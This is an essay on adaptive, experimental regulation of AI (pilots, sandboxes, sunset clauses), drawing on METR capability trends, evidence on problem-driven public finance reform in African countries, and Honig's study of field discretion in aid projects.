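# Adaptive Experimentation as a Model for Regulating AI

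## Adaptive regulation and why AI prompts it

Adaptive regulation means making rules that officials expect to test, monitor and revise on a planned cycle. Its usual opposite is blueprint reform, in which planners design the whole scheme beforehand, often by copying another country's best practice, and then carry it out as planned.

Experiments with law are much older than the technology that has revived interest in them. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, traces them to seventeenth-century France, where they were meant to fit national policy to local needs and budgets. Learning which rules work became an aim only later. In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described states as laboratories that could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". By 2018 more than fifty Dutch statutes let regulators run legal experiments.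 Development reformers reached a similar idea after decades of helping poor countries import institutions that did not work.

### One rule, written twice

Take an imaginary state, with imaginary numbers throughout, whose legislators worry about clinics that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages.

Suppose the legislators pass a blueprint law. In all 400 clinics, a nurse must read every AI draft before it goes out, starting in January and with no end date. In the first year this works well, and nurses catch drafts that confuse doses or miss a warning sign. By the second year the drafts have improved, most nurses approve them within seconds, and the clinics' records show perfect compliance. Vendors have also started selling systems that book tests and renew prescriptions without writing any message, so the nurse has nothing to read. In the third year a wrongly renewed prescription puts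 a patient in hospital. The law covers messages but not actions like this one, so the legislators need a new bill to fix it.

An adaptive law could start from the same nurse-review rule, but with the health department randomly picking forty clinics where a nurse reads only one draft in five, plus any that mentions medication. Each month an auditor employed by the state samples 500 messages from the forty clinics and 500 from the rest, and counts the dangerous errors that reached a patient. After eight months the auditor has found 20 errors in the forty clinics and 24 elsewhere, out of 4,000 messages each. A sample this small could hide a modest gap, but it suggests that nurses who must read everything have begun to skim. The law lets the department adjust the review requirement once a year, so in the second January every clinic moves to the lighter version. During that year the auditor notices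 the systems that book tests, and at the next annual date the department extends review to them. The law expires at the end of the third year unless the legislature renews it, and legislators have nearly three years of error counts to consider when they vote.

That example is a favorable one. If the forty clinics had volunteered, they would probably have been the best-run in the state, so their results would have been a poor guide to the rest. If the vendors had counted the errors themselves, they might have found fewer. Nobody asked the patients of the forty clinics whether they minded having fewer drafts checked.

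### The tools and the feedback loop

The forty clinics are a pilot, meaning a policy tried in a limited place, group or period before a decision on wider use. In Ranchordás's example, a government lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on certain highways, then compares traffic flow and air quality there with those on roads where the old limit still applies.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which firms test products under agreed limits, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. In the imaginary state, a vendor that wanted to send replies without a nurse's involvement might get six months, two clinics and a supervisor with the power to stop the test. Ranchordás distinguishes sandboxes, which are mostly enforcement policies that treat a few chosen firms differently, from legal experiments, which change the law for a representative part of the population under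 a statute written for the purpose. Some sandboxes relax no rules. The French data protection regulator's health care sandbox, for example, offers help with privacy by design but no exemption from European privacy law.

A regulator usually relaxes a rule by granting a waiver, which is a conditional, time-limited release from a specific legal requirement. The expiry date in the clinic law is a sunset clause, which ends a law or agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as the regulator being able to enforce it. The clinic law would have had one if the review rule had started only after the department hired its auditor.

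These tools do little without a feedback loop, in which evidence about a rule's effects reaches people who can change the rule and leads them to change it. A working loop needs a measurement, someone who reads it, authority to change the rule, and a date for deciding whether to do so. The compliance records kept under the blueprint law were a measurement of a sort, but they measured the wrong thing and nobody had to act on them.

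Real proposals can be checked for the same parts. Perault and Babwah Brennen's *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice* offers a model state law for a sandbox in which online platforms test ways to reduce violence. Each test lasts twelve months and can be extended by up to twelve more. Participants report their results to an eleven-person audit committee, which reports to the legislature every year, and the whole scheme expires after four years. The bill therefore includes a way to measure results, a body to review them, and an end date. The legislature keeps the authority to change the underlying law, but it might not read the reports.

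### Why AI invites the approach

AI prompts adaptive regulation partly because nobody can predict with much confidence what a given restriction will do. Perault and Woods (2022), in *A Road Map for Tech Policy Experimentation*, note that advocates argue without data over questions such as whether privacy rules help competition or entrench the largest firms. They conclude that regulators should run trials.

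The other reason is what scholars of technology law call the pacing problem, in which regulators can only react to a technology, and it has changed by the time they do. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, cite a US government audit of sixteen federal rules that took about four years on average to complete, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. They blame part of the delay on procedure and part on organised resistance by industry.

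In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, changing it is easy, but nobody knows enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms and customers have built their investments and habits around it, and change is slow and expensive. Adaptive regulation helps with the first half of the dilemma, since small early trials produce knowledge sooner. It also keeps the rule easy to change, but it does much less to keep the technology easy to change. A successful pilot may even entrench the technology faster. For example, forty clinics may have retrained their staff around the software by the time of the review.

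How quickly the window closes depends on the pace of AI, and the most familiar measure of that pace is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In its first data set, METR (2026) had found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. At the 3.6-month rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6 over *t* months, which gives the figures below.

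| Length of the measure | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-month pilot | 2.2 | about 5-fold | about 2-fold |
| Twelve-month sandbox test | 3.3 | about 10-fold | about 3-fold |
| Two-year sunset | 6.7 | about 100-fold | about 11-fold |

The last column gives reason for caution about the one before it, because a change in the trend changes the two-year figure by a factor of nine. The current doubling time looks fairly solid as a description of the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But even a 10% error in the doubling time would put the two-year multiple anywhere between about 67 and 170.

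It is harder to say what a hundredfold rise would mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The gains are also concentrated in work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's curve with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies reported. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the curve implied.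 So the trend may not hold outside benchmarks, or at all.

A health department can't tell from gains in AI capability, such as longer time horizons, how many wrong doses reach patients. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes per message but do more damage with each one once it can act by itself. It is safer to infer that the model in the clinics will probably change during an eight-month pilot. The pilot's result will then become outdated, so the auditor has to keep counting after the pilot ends. Rapid change is also a problem for adaptive rules, because if the department shortens its pilots to keep up, the auditor has fewer messages to count and the evidence is weaker.

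### Capture, mimicry and premature load

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator that depends on firms for its data, technical knowledge and sense of what is feasible can come to see the problem as they do. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that sandboxes are especially prone to capture, and that regulators also learn from an unrepresentative set of firms. Ordinary rulemaking is vulnerable too. Cohen and colleagues recall the mass of comments that broadband companies secretly organised to influence the US telecoms regulator, and note that regulators generally give industry's contributions disproportionate attention. An experiment concentrates contact between regulator and firm, so it matters more who else takes part.

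The second, less visible way to fail is what Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call isomorphic mimicry. An organisation adopts the outward form of a working institution without its function, and so keeps its legitimacy. In their example from the Solomon Islands, foreign donors supported a courthouse and a jail after a period of violence, each at a cost of millions of dollars. In its first year the courthouse was used twice, magistrates seldom visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

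Mimicry often comes with premature load bearing, which means asking a weak institution to do too much too soon. Donors help set up a ministry on a foreign model and immediately give it all the duties of the original. When it fails, the standard responses are a better policy, more training or more money, and Pritchett and colleagues describe how these leave the ministry overloaded. They later proposed problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), in which local officials pick a problem, try small steps, review the results and adjust.

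Premature load bearing and mimicry both apply readily to AI. A new AI office with a handful of staff and a duty to vet thousands of systems in its first year has been given more work than it can handle. A clinic whose nurses approve AI-written drafts in seconds is a small-scale example of mimicry, because the nurses appear to review the drafts but don't take the time to check them. Adaptive regulation does not automatically prevent mimicry, because officials can also mimic a feedback loop by publishing annual reports on time and changing nothing in response.

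Pritchett and colleagues accept blueprints for some problems. A vaccine that works should go everywhere, and there are only a few ways to stop hyperinflation. They object to importing ready-made answers for work that depends on huge numbers of discretionary decisions, such as teaching or judging. Some AI rules may also suit a blueprint. If developers were required to report serious accidents, for example, a pilot would probably help only with the details of the reporting form.

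### The argument over experiments in technology law

Perault and Woods make a political case for temporary rules as well as a scientific one. They argue that when a law may last a generation, its backers ask for everything and its opponents treat defeat as a catastrophe, so nothing passes. A temporary rule lowers the stakes. They want participants to share data, ideally overseen by a trusted third party, and to be protected from liability. They also want clear hypotheses, random assignment where possible, and limits on time and scope. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in the liability protection.

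That condition fits poorly with the feedback loop. Perault and Woods suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could draw out candid data by holding workshops and promising to use what it hears only for nonbinding guidance. Firms might well speak more freely, but the agency would give up its authority to base rules or enforcement on what it learned.

Some supporters of regulatory experiments want stricter oversight. Cohen and colleagues, for example, propose "policy sandboxes" in which regulators impose more oversight than usual and adjust its settings as they learn. An experiment can tighten a rule as easily as relax it, and much of the dispute over sandboxes is about which to try first. Allen, the sharpest critic, grants that the evidence from ten years of financial sandboxes suggests that participating firms benefited, but finds almost no evidence on whether anyone else did. Allen also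 doubts that generative AI will outgrow its limitations as it scales. That argument looks weaker after the gains METR has measured, but the complaint about missing evidence does not depend on it.

Lawyers have traditionally objected that adaptive regulation weakens legal certainty, because people find it harder to know what the law requires when officials may rewrite a rule every year. Courts and scholars in France, Germany and the Netherlands long doubted that legal experiments were constitutional, but Ranchordás reports that they now generally accept them if a statute fixes the experiment's objectives, duration and evaluation criteria. These conditions address much of the objection, since a firm can plan for a scheduled review more easily than for a surprise amendment. They help less when politicians end the trial early or ignore the criteria, and Ranchordás finds that politicisation and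 premature endings are both common. A badly designed experiment may be worse than none, because it makes a decision that was already made look scientific.

Government experiments can also put people at risk. Families beside the faster highways breathe whatever pollution the test produces, and patients in the forty clinics get fewer checks than patients across town. Perault and Woods reply that medicine runs trials where lives are at stake, and that inaction does harm too. Both points are true, but medical researchers normally need their subjects' consent and an ethics board's approval. The model law from Perault and Babwah Brennen requires platforms to warn consumers that a product is under test and may expose them to risk, but it counts a statement in the terms of service, which hardly anyone reads, as clear and conspicuous. Cohen and colleagues would go further and give regulators power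 to impose human-subjects oversight on digital services.

The hardest objection to adaptive regulation concerns irreversible harms. Trial and error works when the errors are survivable and stay local. Brandeis could assume that the effects of a bad law in Oklahoma would stay in Oklahoma, but software spreads across borders, and the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) cannot recall it once strangers have downloaded copies. If such a model helped somebody make a biological weapon, regulators would learn of the danger too late to prevent the harm. For risks of this kind, the experiment has to happen in a laboratory before release, and a cautious fixed rule may be the better choice until it has. The case for experimenting is much stronger for drafting errors in clinics, where each mistake is local and an auditor can count it.

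Most real schemes fall somewhere between the clinic and the weapon. General arguments don't settle these cases, but the schemes' records might. For each scheme, it helps to know what the government tried, whether it chose the participants or they volunteered, what it measured, and who did the measuring. It also helps to know how the rule changed afterwards, whether it would have changed anyway, and who gained among the public, the firms in the trial, and the officials who could announce it.

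## Public finance reform in six African countries

Public finance management covers how a government raises money, writes its budget, spends the money, records the spending and audits the accounts. Donors have spent heavily on rebuilding these systems in poor countries, usually from a blueprint. Their commitments grew from $85 million in 1995 to $931 million in 2007, according to *Evaluation of Donor Support to Public Financial Management (PFM) Reform* (de Renzio, Andrews and Mills, 2010). The programmes tended to include the same few reforms, such as multi-year budget plans and a computer system to control spending. Because so many governments adopted similar reforms, and donors later graded their finance systems on a common scale, public finance is one of the better fields for testing the blueprint approach with data.

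### The blueprint record

The scale, Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability (PEFA), grades about 70 aspects of a finance system from A to D against international good practice. Andrews (2010), in *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?*, collected the grades of 31 African governments and counted an A as 4 and a D as 1. Three people working separately then sorted 64 of the aspects into law and practice. An aspect counted as law if a government could earn a C mostly by adopting a rule or procedure, and as practice if a C required evidence that officials were doing the work. For example, a government could get a C for having a budget calendar even if it kept missing the dates, but it had to produce forecasts to get a C for forecasting. Andrews also separated tasks that a few central officials perform from tasks that many offices share.

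| What the grade covers | Average grade (1 to 4) | Countries with a D, out of 31 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and procedures | 2.33 | 6.6 |
| Practice | 1.91 | 13.5 |
| Work done by a few central officials | 2.42 | 5.8 |
| Work spread across many offices | 1.97 | 12.9 |

Three-quarters of all the D grades went to aspects that concerned practice. That figure slightly overstates the gap, because 38 of the 64 aspects concerned practice, so the averages in the table are a fairer comparison. Parliaments averaged 2.37 for debating the budget but only 1.68 for examining the audit of how the government spent it.

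These numbers compare law with practice at one date, so they do not show whether laws improved while practice stood still. Some of the gap also comes from the sorting rule, which put aspects in the practice group because a C was harder to get on them. The standard is debatable too, since Andrews points out that most rich countries do not legislate multi-year budgets either. Some reformers would add that new laws need a few years to take hold, but Andrews replies that time helps only governments that use it well. Andrews later developed PDIA, and so has a stake in the older approach looking bad.

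In *Out of Africa*, Cole (2013) similarly wrote that about 90% of African countries score lower on implementing laws than on passing them, with the Gambia, Seychelles and Ethiopia among the exceptions. Cole, who ran the Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative (CABRI), a network of African finance ministries, drew on Andrews's analysis, so this is much the same evidence counted by country. De Renzio, Andrews and Mills studied a larger sample of 100 countries. They found that an extra $40 million to $50 million a year in donor support was associated with only about half a grade's improvement, roughly from C to C+, and that the link was stronger for rules than for practice. They could not tell whether the money had improved the systems or had gone to governments that were already improving.

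Sometimes the results were worse. Richard Allen (2013), then a consultant to the International Monetary Fund, repeats in *Book Review* Andrews's example of Honduras, where reforms cost more than $700 million while governance scores fell. (This is not the Allen who criticises financial sandboxes.) Andrews's explanation is that governments often start reforms to signal to donors that they deserve support, in which case passing a new law achieves most of what they want.

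Andrews accepts that the blueprints gave many countries better laws and stronger treasuries, and achieved more than that in the better-run countries. The blueprints did worst where a reform depended on thousands of people outside the finance ministry changing their daily work.

### Mozambique's first reform

Mozambique was one of the blueprint's successes. Its government passed a new budget law in 2002 and began building a national computer system for spending, modelled on a Brazilian one, with a large team of Brazilian consultants. *Opening Adaptation Windows onto Public Financial Management Reform Gaps in Mozambique* (Andrews, McNaught and Samji, 2018) reports that the unit in charge spent more than $70 million between 2004 and 2008. By then at least 80% of the government's own receipts and payments went through a single treasury account, and Mozambique had the second-highest average PEFA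 grade in Africa.

Nobody, however, had collected evidence on whether officials followed the system's controls. In 2009, Andrews and a World Bank team split Mozambique's grades to compare law with practice, and practice scored more than a full grade lower. The gap between central offices and everyone else was even wider, about the difference between a B and a D+.

The team then held a two-day workshop for more than thirty officials and asked each to score the system anonymously. Officials in the central finance ministry, who had designed the new laws and procedures, gave it 8.3 out of 10. Provincial finance directors gave it 7.3, and officials from other ministries, districts and towns gave it 6.6. In discussion, district officials said their electricity was too unreliable for them to enter every transaction. Some also missed the old paper records, which they could have used to defend themselves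 in an audit.

At first this changed very little. The finance ministry kept its ten-year plan, which continued the old approach. The unit running the reforms disputed the grades but agreed to the first internal audit of transactions in its own system. More importantly, officials in health, education, agriculture and justice asked the World Bank for a project to fix the problems in their own sectors, and that project became an early trial of PDIA.

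### PDIA, step by step

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2012), in *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)*, gave the method four principles and set each against what donors usually did:

- Local officials name and define the problem. Donors had tended to arrive with a packaged solution.
- Superiors encourage officials to experiment, where a normal project plan would require them to carry out the design exactly.
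- Evidence returns quickly enough to shape the next attempt. Conventional evaluations come at the end.
- Many kinds of people take part, including those who will have to do the new work, so that the reform does not belong to a few outside experts.

The second principle depends on the authorising environment, meaning the people whose permission and support a reform team needs in order to act.

*The Challenge of Building (Real) State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2015) uses a classroom exercise to show when a blueprint is enough. Officials first plan a drive from St Louis to Los Angeles in 2015, which everyone finishes quickly because the roads exist and the map is reliable. They then plan a journey from St Louis to the west coast in 1804, with a nearly blank map. They usually end up proposing a mixed team that travels for a few days, stops to record what it has found, sends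 for help if needed, and picks the next direction. A blueprint is enough for the 2015 drive, but PDIA is better suited to the 1804 journey. It can be hard to know beforehand which kind of journey a reform will be, and Mozambique's finance ministry had thought its reform was like the 2015 drive.

Andrews (2018), in *Contributing to a Problem Driven Project in Mozambique*, describes how the health team chose a problem and began work on it. Andrews and the World Bank team asked the health minister which failure was most worrying, and the minister named the number of women dying in pregnancy and childbirth in certain provinces. The minister then authorised a group of civil servants from several departments to work on it. They collected death rates by province to show how large the problem was and where it was worst.

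Next the team asked why the women were dying, then asked why about each answer, until they reached what looked like root causes. They drew the causes as a fishbone diagram, with the problem at the head and the causes branching off the spine. When they took the diagram to the provinces, health workers told them that the most important cause by far was that medicines were reaching health posts late or not at all. The team then went to the warehouses to check.

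The team had to win authorisation repeatedly. It returned to the minister with the death rates and again with the diagram. It also needed the minister's consent to narrow its work from maternal deaths to the supply of medicines. The head of the central medicines store then took over as leader. Allowing this change was probably the method's most useful contribution in Mozambique, because a project with a fixed design for reducing maternal deaths would have had trouble turning into a project about warehouses.

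The teams were slow to reach the stage of taking small steps. Only the health, education and justice teams had finished diagnosing their problems by mid-2011, and only health and education joined the final project, which started in 2014. The World Bank paid for it through its Program for Results, which releases money when a government reaches agreed results and leaves the method open. Each team set targets by describing what its problem would look like if solved, at six-month intervals up to four years ahead. People who worked close to the problem would then pick an idea and try it, stop at a set point to assess it with a coach, adjust it and try again.

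The work spread as a small central team recruited provincial officials, who recruited others, until it reached health centres and more than 1,000 schools. Many of the schools had been losing funds because they did not meet the conditions for receiving them, and principals, parents and local officials tried out ways to comply.

By April 2018, the share of treatment sites that had run out of key medicines had fallen from 27% to 5%, and more than 80% of health centres were filling in their medicine requests properly. It is hard to say how much of this was due to PDIA. The project paid for results, and Andrews acknowledges that these payments are described as important in the project's status reports. For part of that period, the US aid agency was also paying the medicines store for verified improvements, under a scheme that had grown out of the team's diagnosis. Andrews compares the project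 favourably with a conventional finance programme that ran at the same time, and notes that weak controls contributed to a corruption crisis in 2016. But the two programmes had different aims as well as different methods, and Andrews helped to invent PDIA. Donors in Maputo who criticised the project complained mostly about the delay. Andrews blames this on the World Bank's way of preparing projects, in which work advanced mainly during staff visits every three or four months.

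### Six teams in eight months

CABRI and the Harvard group tried the same thing much faster. Their programme gave teams of officials an online course, two workshops and visiting coaches, and seven countries completed the first round in 2017, according to CABRI's *Building PFM Capabilities*. The second round has the best outside evidence. Lawson and Harris (2023), in *Is the problem driven iterative adaptation approach (PDIA) a panacea*, followed its six teams, each of six mid-level to senior officials, for the eight months of the programme and a few months beyond. In every country a senior official endorsed the team and its chosen problem.

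Lawson and Harris interviewed and observed participants at the opening workshop in Pretoria in May 2018 and the closing one in Dakar that December. They read the coaches' reports and a random sample of the coursework, visited three of the countries, and surveyed the 36 participants before and after. Thirty answered the first survey and 24 the second. By the end, they judged that the Central African Republic, Lesotho and Liberia had made progress but Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria had not.

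| Country | Problem the team chose | What had changed | The official who endorsed the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Ministries left their domestic investment budgets unspent | New procurement protocol; guidelines and a budget line for feasibility studies | Two senior officials, both active and influential |
| Lesotho | The finance ministry did not know how much cash ministries needed, or when | Cash monitoring unit; monthly reconciliation of accounts; many bank accounts closed | Not engaged enough |
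| Liberia | Too little money for public investment, some of it unspent | Task force on the wage bill; a stated policy of raising the investment budget | Too little influence |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Budgets did not produce the intended results | Training; reviews of projects that had stalled | Not engaged enough |
| Ghana | Ministries overspent their budgets | Training in costing projects; a proposal to list unpaid bills | Not engaged enough |
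| Nigeria | Too little money for primary health care | No room in the budget, though donors gave more | Engaged, but too little influence |

The countries judged to have made progress differ less from the others than the verdicts suggest. Liberia's task force and policy statement do not look much more solid than Côte d'Ivoire's training and project reviews. Lawson and Harris think there was little risk of isomorphic mimicry, since the teams mostly changed procedures and passed no new laws. But a protocol or a committee can exist only on paper just as easily as a law can, so this is only partly reassuring.

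Only the Central African Republic's results include an outcome that can be counted, the execution rate, which is the share of budgeted money that a ministry spends. Between 2017 and 2019, the rate for domestically financed investment rose from 1% to 56% in health and from 17% to 40% in education. The country also had the worst scores of the six on the World Bank's governance indicators, so an easy setting does not explain the gain. The gain is also consistent with the team's measures, since a ministry can hardly begin a building project before someone has paid for the feasibility study and the procurement office has handled the contract.

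The baseline comes from the year before the programme began, so the rise in execution rates includes the effect of anything else that changed in between, such as a calmer year in an unstable country. A health ministry that had spent 1% of its investment budget was also very likely to do better the next time, whatever anyone tried. An execution rate measures whether money was spent and is weak evidence of what the government got for it.

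With no comparison group, nobody knows what the six finance ministries would have done without the programme. The countries also applied to take part, so their governments already wanted to fix something. Lawson and Harris say that they did not try to measure a causal effect. An earlier version of the evaluation, *Interim Evaluation of the CABRI Building PFM Capabilities programme* (Lawson, Hegarty and colleagues, 2020), called three successes out of six impressive, because development agencies' own figures put the failure rate of conventional public sector projects at 40% to 70%. But those figures imply that 30% to 60% of such projects succeed, and three out of six is within that range. Even if only 30% succeeded, six conventional projects would produce three or more successes by chance about one time in four. Speed is a better argument for PDIA, since the teams took eight months over problems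 on which conventional projects spend years. That argument is weaker because the evaluators counted progress on a problem, which is an easier test than solving it.

The evidence on skills is weaker. Between 71% and 91% of respondents to the December survey reported significant improvement in each of five skills, such as analysing problems and working with other departments, and at least three-quarters credited the programme. Only three of the 24 responses came from Ghana and Nigeria combined, so the survey barely covers two of the three stalled teams. Lawson and Harris noticed better presentations in Dakar than in Pretoria, and one Liberian official had already used the programme's approach to consultation in separate work on the government's wage bill. They visited only the three countries that progressed. They chose these countries partly for geography and language and partly because the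 teams were organised enough to host a visit, and they warn that this may have biased their findings.

### Why the political problems did not move

Ghana's team first treated ministries' overspending as a control problem, so it proposed tighter limits on unbudgeted spending and considered naming the ministries that broke them. It then found that senior people in government had authorized many of the overspends. Naming and shaming was politically unacceptable, and tighter limits would only have blocked payments that powerful people wanted to make. The team had learned what was behind much of the overspending, but it had no authority over the people responsible.

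The other two stalled teams faced a similar obstacle. Côte d'Ivoire's team spent most of the eight months on diagnosis and traced part of its problem to a lack of discipline in how the government spent its budget, which the team could not impose through the training it was able to offer. Nigeria's team wanted more money for health from a government that was cutting most budgets after a recession. Its sponsor, the head of the federal budget office, supported the work but could not persuade other leaders to meet the team or share data with it.

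In the Central African Republic, by contrast, ministries wanted to spend their investment budgets, and the obstacles were mostly procedural. A small experiment can fix a procedure, and people will generally adopt a fix that gives them something they already want. Experiments are much less useful when someone benefits from the problem.

Lawson and Harris attribute much of the difference to the authorising environment. The Central African Republic, with its two active sponsors, fits that explanation well, but Lesotho and Liberia fit it less well. They report that Lesotho's sponsor was not engaged enough and that Liberia's had little influence because she had served under the previous government, yet both teams progressed. Their account does not quite agree with the 2020 evaluation, which reported influential sponsors in all three successful countries. Circumstances seem to have helped Liberia's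 team. The economy was worsening and the IMF had suspended its lending programme, which pushed the government to cut running costs and protect investment, as the team wanted.

The time teams had for the work matches their results more closely. The teams in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Nigeria could not meet every week or often lacked enough members when they did. In Nigeria, the main working period fell when officials were preparing the next year's budget. But it is hard to tell cause from effect. Superiors who cared about the problem would have freed their staff to work on it, and officials who have learned that a problem cannot be solved for political reasons may skip meetings.

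### Richard Allen's five objections

Richard Allen had expected trouble of this kind. In 2013 Allen thought PDIA was perhaps the most promising route to successful reform, but had become much more doubtful by 2017, when its inventors published their book on it. Allen's review of the book, published on the IMF's public finance blog (IMF 2017), makes five criticisms.

Allen's first criticism was that the book offered very little evidence of better results. It relied on Sweden's budget reforms of the 1990s, which took place in a rich country with strong institutions. Second, he argued that problems and solutions are hard to separate. A government that cannot pay its bills on time will usually end up with a treasury account and a standard computer system, and international professional standards already determine most of what an internal audit office does. Third, he found the book vague because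 it never clearly defined terms such as "change agents". Fourth, he thought PDIA assumed far more time, money and freedom to experiment than poor countries have. Fifth, he thought it gave a technical answer to problems that are political at root. Allen suggested that PDIA might do better on smaller issues, where politics interferes less, and hoped that CABRI's pilots would settle some of these questions.

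The pilots went a fair way towards doing so. They supplied the missing evidence from poor countries, which was mixed. It supported the worry about time. The evidence from Lesotho partly supports the second point, because Lawson and Harris expect the country's cash reforms to lead eventually to a single treasury account, for which conventional technical help would have to supply the computers and the legal framework. They also say that their findings on politics largely support Allen, at least over eight months.

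PDIA's answer to the political objection is that a team should build support as it works. The team picks a sponsor who cares about the problem, shows early results, and uses them to win over more powerful people. Lawson and Harris think that the six teams may not have had long enough to do this, and that a single team of six people in each country was too small. In Sri Lanka, where they regard PDIA as having worked better, five teams tackled related parts of one economic problem. The 2020 evaluation recommended running the program for twenty months instead of eight, in fewer countries, and choosing the senior official and that official's problem before the team. These changes are sensible, but they narrow the claim for PDIA. If it works on problems that a powerful person already wants to solve, it makes good use of existing political will, but it is doubtful as a way to create more. Lawson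 and Harris's data end about a year after the launch, so they cannot show whether the gains lasted or whether the stalled teams made progress later.

In 2025 Richard Allen was still arguing with reformers, this time over an initiative that starts from the outcomes a government wants. Its supporters replied on the IMF's blog (2025) that they wanted to make better use of the existing tools of finance reform rather than replace them. Allen had come to a similar view of PDIA. He thought some of its techniques could usefully complement the conventional approach.

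### From finance ministries to regulators

An AI regulator could copy parts of this directly. In Mozambique, an anonymous questionnaire showed in a morning that central officials rated their own rules well above how the people who had to use them did. A regulator could put the same questions to hospital staff or to people whose job applications a program has screened, and would probably learn more than from the firms' compliance reports. It could also use PDIA on its own work. If reports of AI accidents were piling up unread, a small team could find out why, change how the office sorts them, and check the backlog again a few weeks later, without altering anybody's legal duties.

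The teams in the CABRI programme were mostly trying to repair their own government's procedures, and could change a form or a protocol once a superior agreed. A regulator that wants to change what a company must do generally needs legal powers and a formal process, and the company may fight the change in court. PDIA also depends on candour from those who live with the problem. Mozambique's provincial health workers had good reason to be frank about missing medicines, because they wanted them. A software vendor helping to define the problem with its own product would have reason to prefer a diagnosis that was cheap to fix. Drawing in many participants helped the health team find the right problem, but doing the same in AI regulation could let industry steer the regulator towards a mistaken diagnosis from the start.

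Ghana's case is the closest of the six to regulation. Its finance ministry set limits for other ministries, some of which had good reasons to exceed them and senior permission to do so. An AI regulator could be in much the same position if its government cared more about attracting AI companies than about enforcing the rules on them.

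## Field discretion in 14,000 aid projects

Most of the evidence on PDIA comes from a few countries, and much of it comes from people who helped invent the method. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, used far more projects to test the related idea that aid agencies cope better with unstable countries if they leave more decisions to field staff.

Field staff know things that headquarters cannot check. Honig imagines an agency that runs a youth training scheme with a ministry whose minister is about to lose favour. A well-informed field worker would start bringing career civil servants onto the steering committee before the minister falls. But the worker can't prove the minister will fall, so a manager who wants evidence for every change would probably say no. Staff who can never act on what they learn also have little reason to learn it. Tight control does limit corruption,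 favouritism and bad judgment. Honig claims only that discretion becomes more valuable relative to control as a country becomes less predictable.

Pressure from politicians at home may keep agencies from adapting. An agency that fears for its budget sets targets that produce numbers it can show the legislature. A senior official at USAID, the American aid agency, told Honig that the agency was under siege from Congress. The fear was reasonable, since the US government closed USAID in 2025.

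### How Honig measured success, fragility and autonomy

Honig collected ratings for more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies, in some cases by hiring assistants to copy them out of individual evaluation reports. The fragility index Honig used starts in 1994, so the main regression covers 9,312 projects completed up to 2013.

The agency's staff, its evaluation office or an outside contractor rated each project from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory). The rating is meant to reflect the project's relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, sustainability and impact, and the average was 4.3. As a check, Honig graded about a dozen World Bank projects from their archived files without knowing their ratings, and the grades never differed from the Bank's by more than one point.

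Honig measured unpredictability with the State Fragility Index, which scores each country every year on security, governance, and economic and social development. Scores in the sample run from 0 to 25, and higher scores mean more fragile states. In 2014 Armenia scored 7 and Nigeria 17.

Autonomy was harder to measure, because no agency publishes how much its field staff may decide. Honig averaged five indicators from surveys that monitored an international agreement on aid. Two concern the agency's freedom from its own politicians: whether it must spend its money on goods from the donor country, and whether it delivers the sums it forecast. The other three concern its willingness to give up control, such as whether it uses the recipient government's procurement system rather than its own. None of the five measures field discretion directly. Honig also asked 28 aid experts to what extent each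 agency's country offices could make important decisions, and their answers correlated fairly well with his five-indicator average (0.73).

### The size of the effect

Honig's basic regression predicts a project's rating like this:

rating = agency's baseline − 0.170 × fragility + 0.205 × fragility × autonomy

Each extra point of fragility lowers a project's rating by 0.170 minus 0.205 times the agency's autonomy score. That is about 0.055 of a point for the least autonomous agency in the sample, which scored 0.56, and about 0.006 for the most autonomous, which scored 0.80. The least autonomous agency's ratings would be 0.55 lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia, and the most autonomous agency's would be 0.06 lower.

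Projects do worse in fragile states, and the drop is much smaller at agencies that give field staff more discretion. But even the larger drop is only about half a standard deviation of the ratings, and most agencies have similar autonomy scores. The equation predicts a fall of 0.45 points for the World Bank and 0.33 for the Asian Development Bank. When Honig compared projects only with others in the same narrow sector, the coefficient on autonomy fell by nearly half.

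The regression gives each agency its own baseline, so it doesn't matter if some agencies mark more generously than others. But because it compares each agency only with itself, it can't show whether an autonomous agency gets better results in Nigeria than a tightly controlled one. A subtler bias could remain if agencies that trust their staff let them grade more generously in chaotic places. When Honig controlled for who had done the rating, the coefficient barely changed. Honig also found no sign that autonomous agencies were choosing easier countries or sectors.

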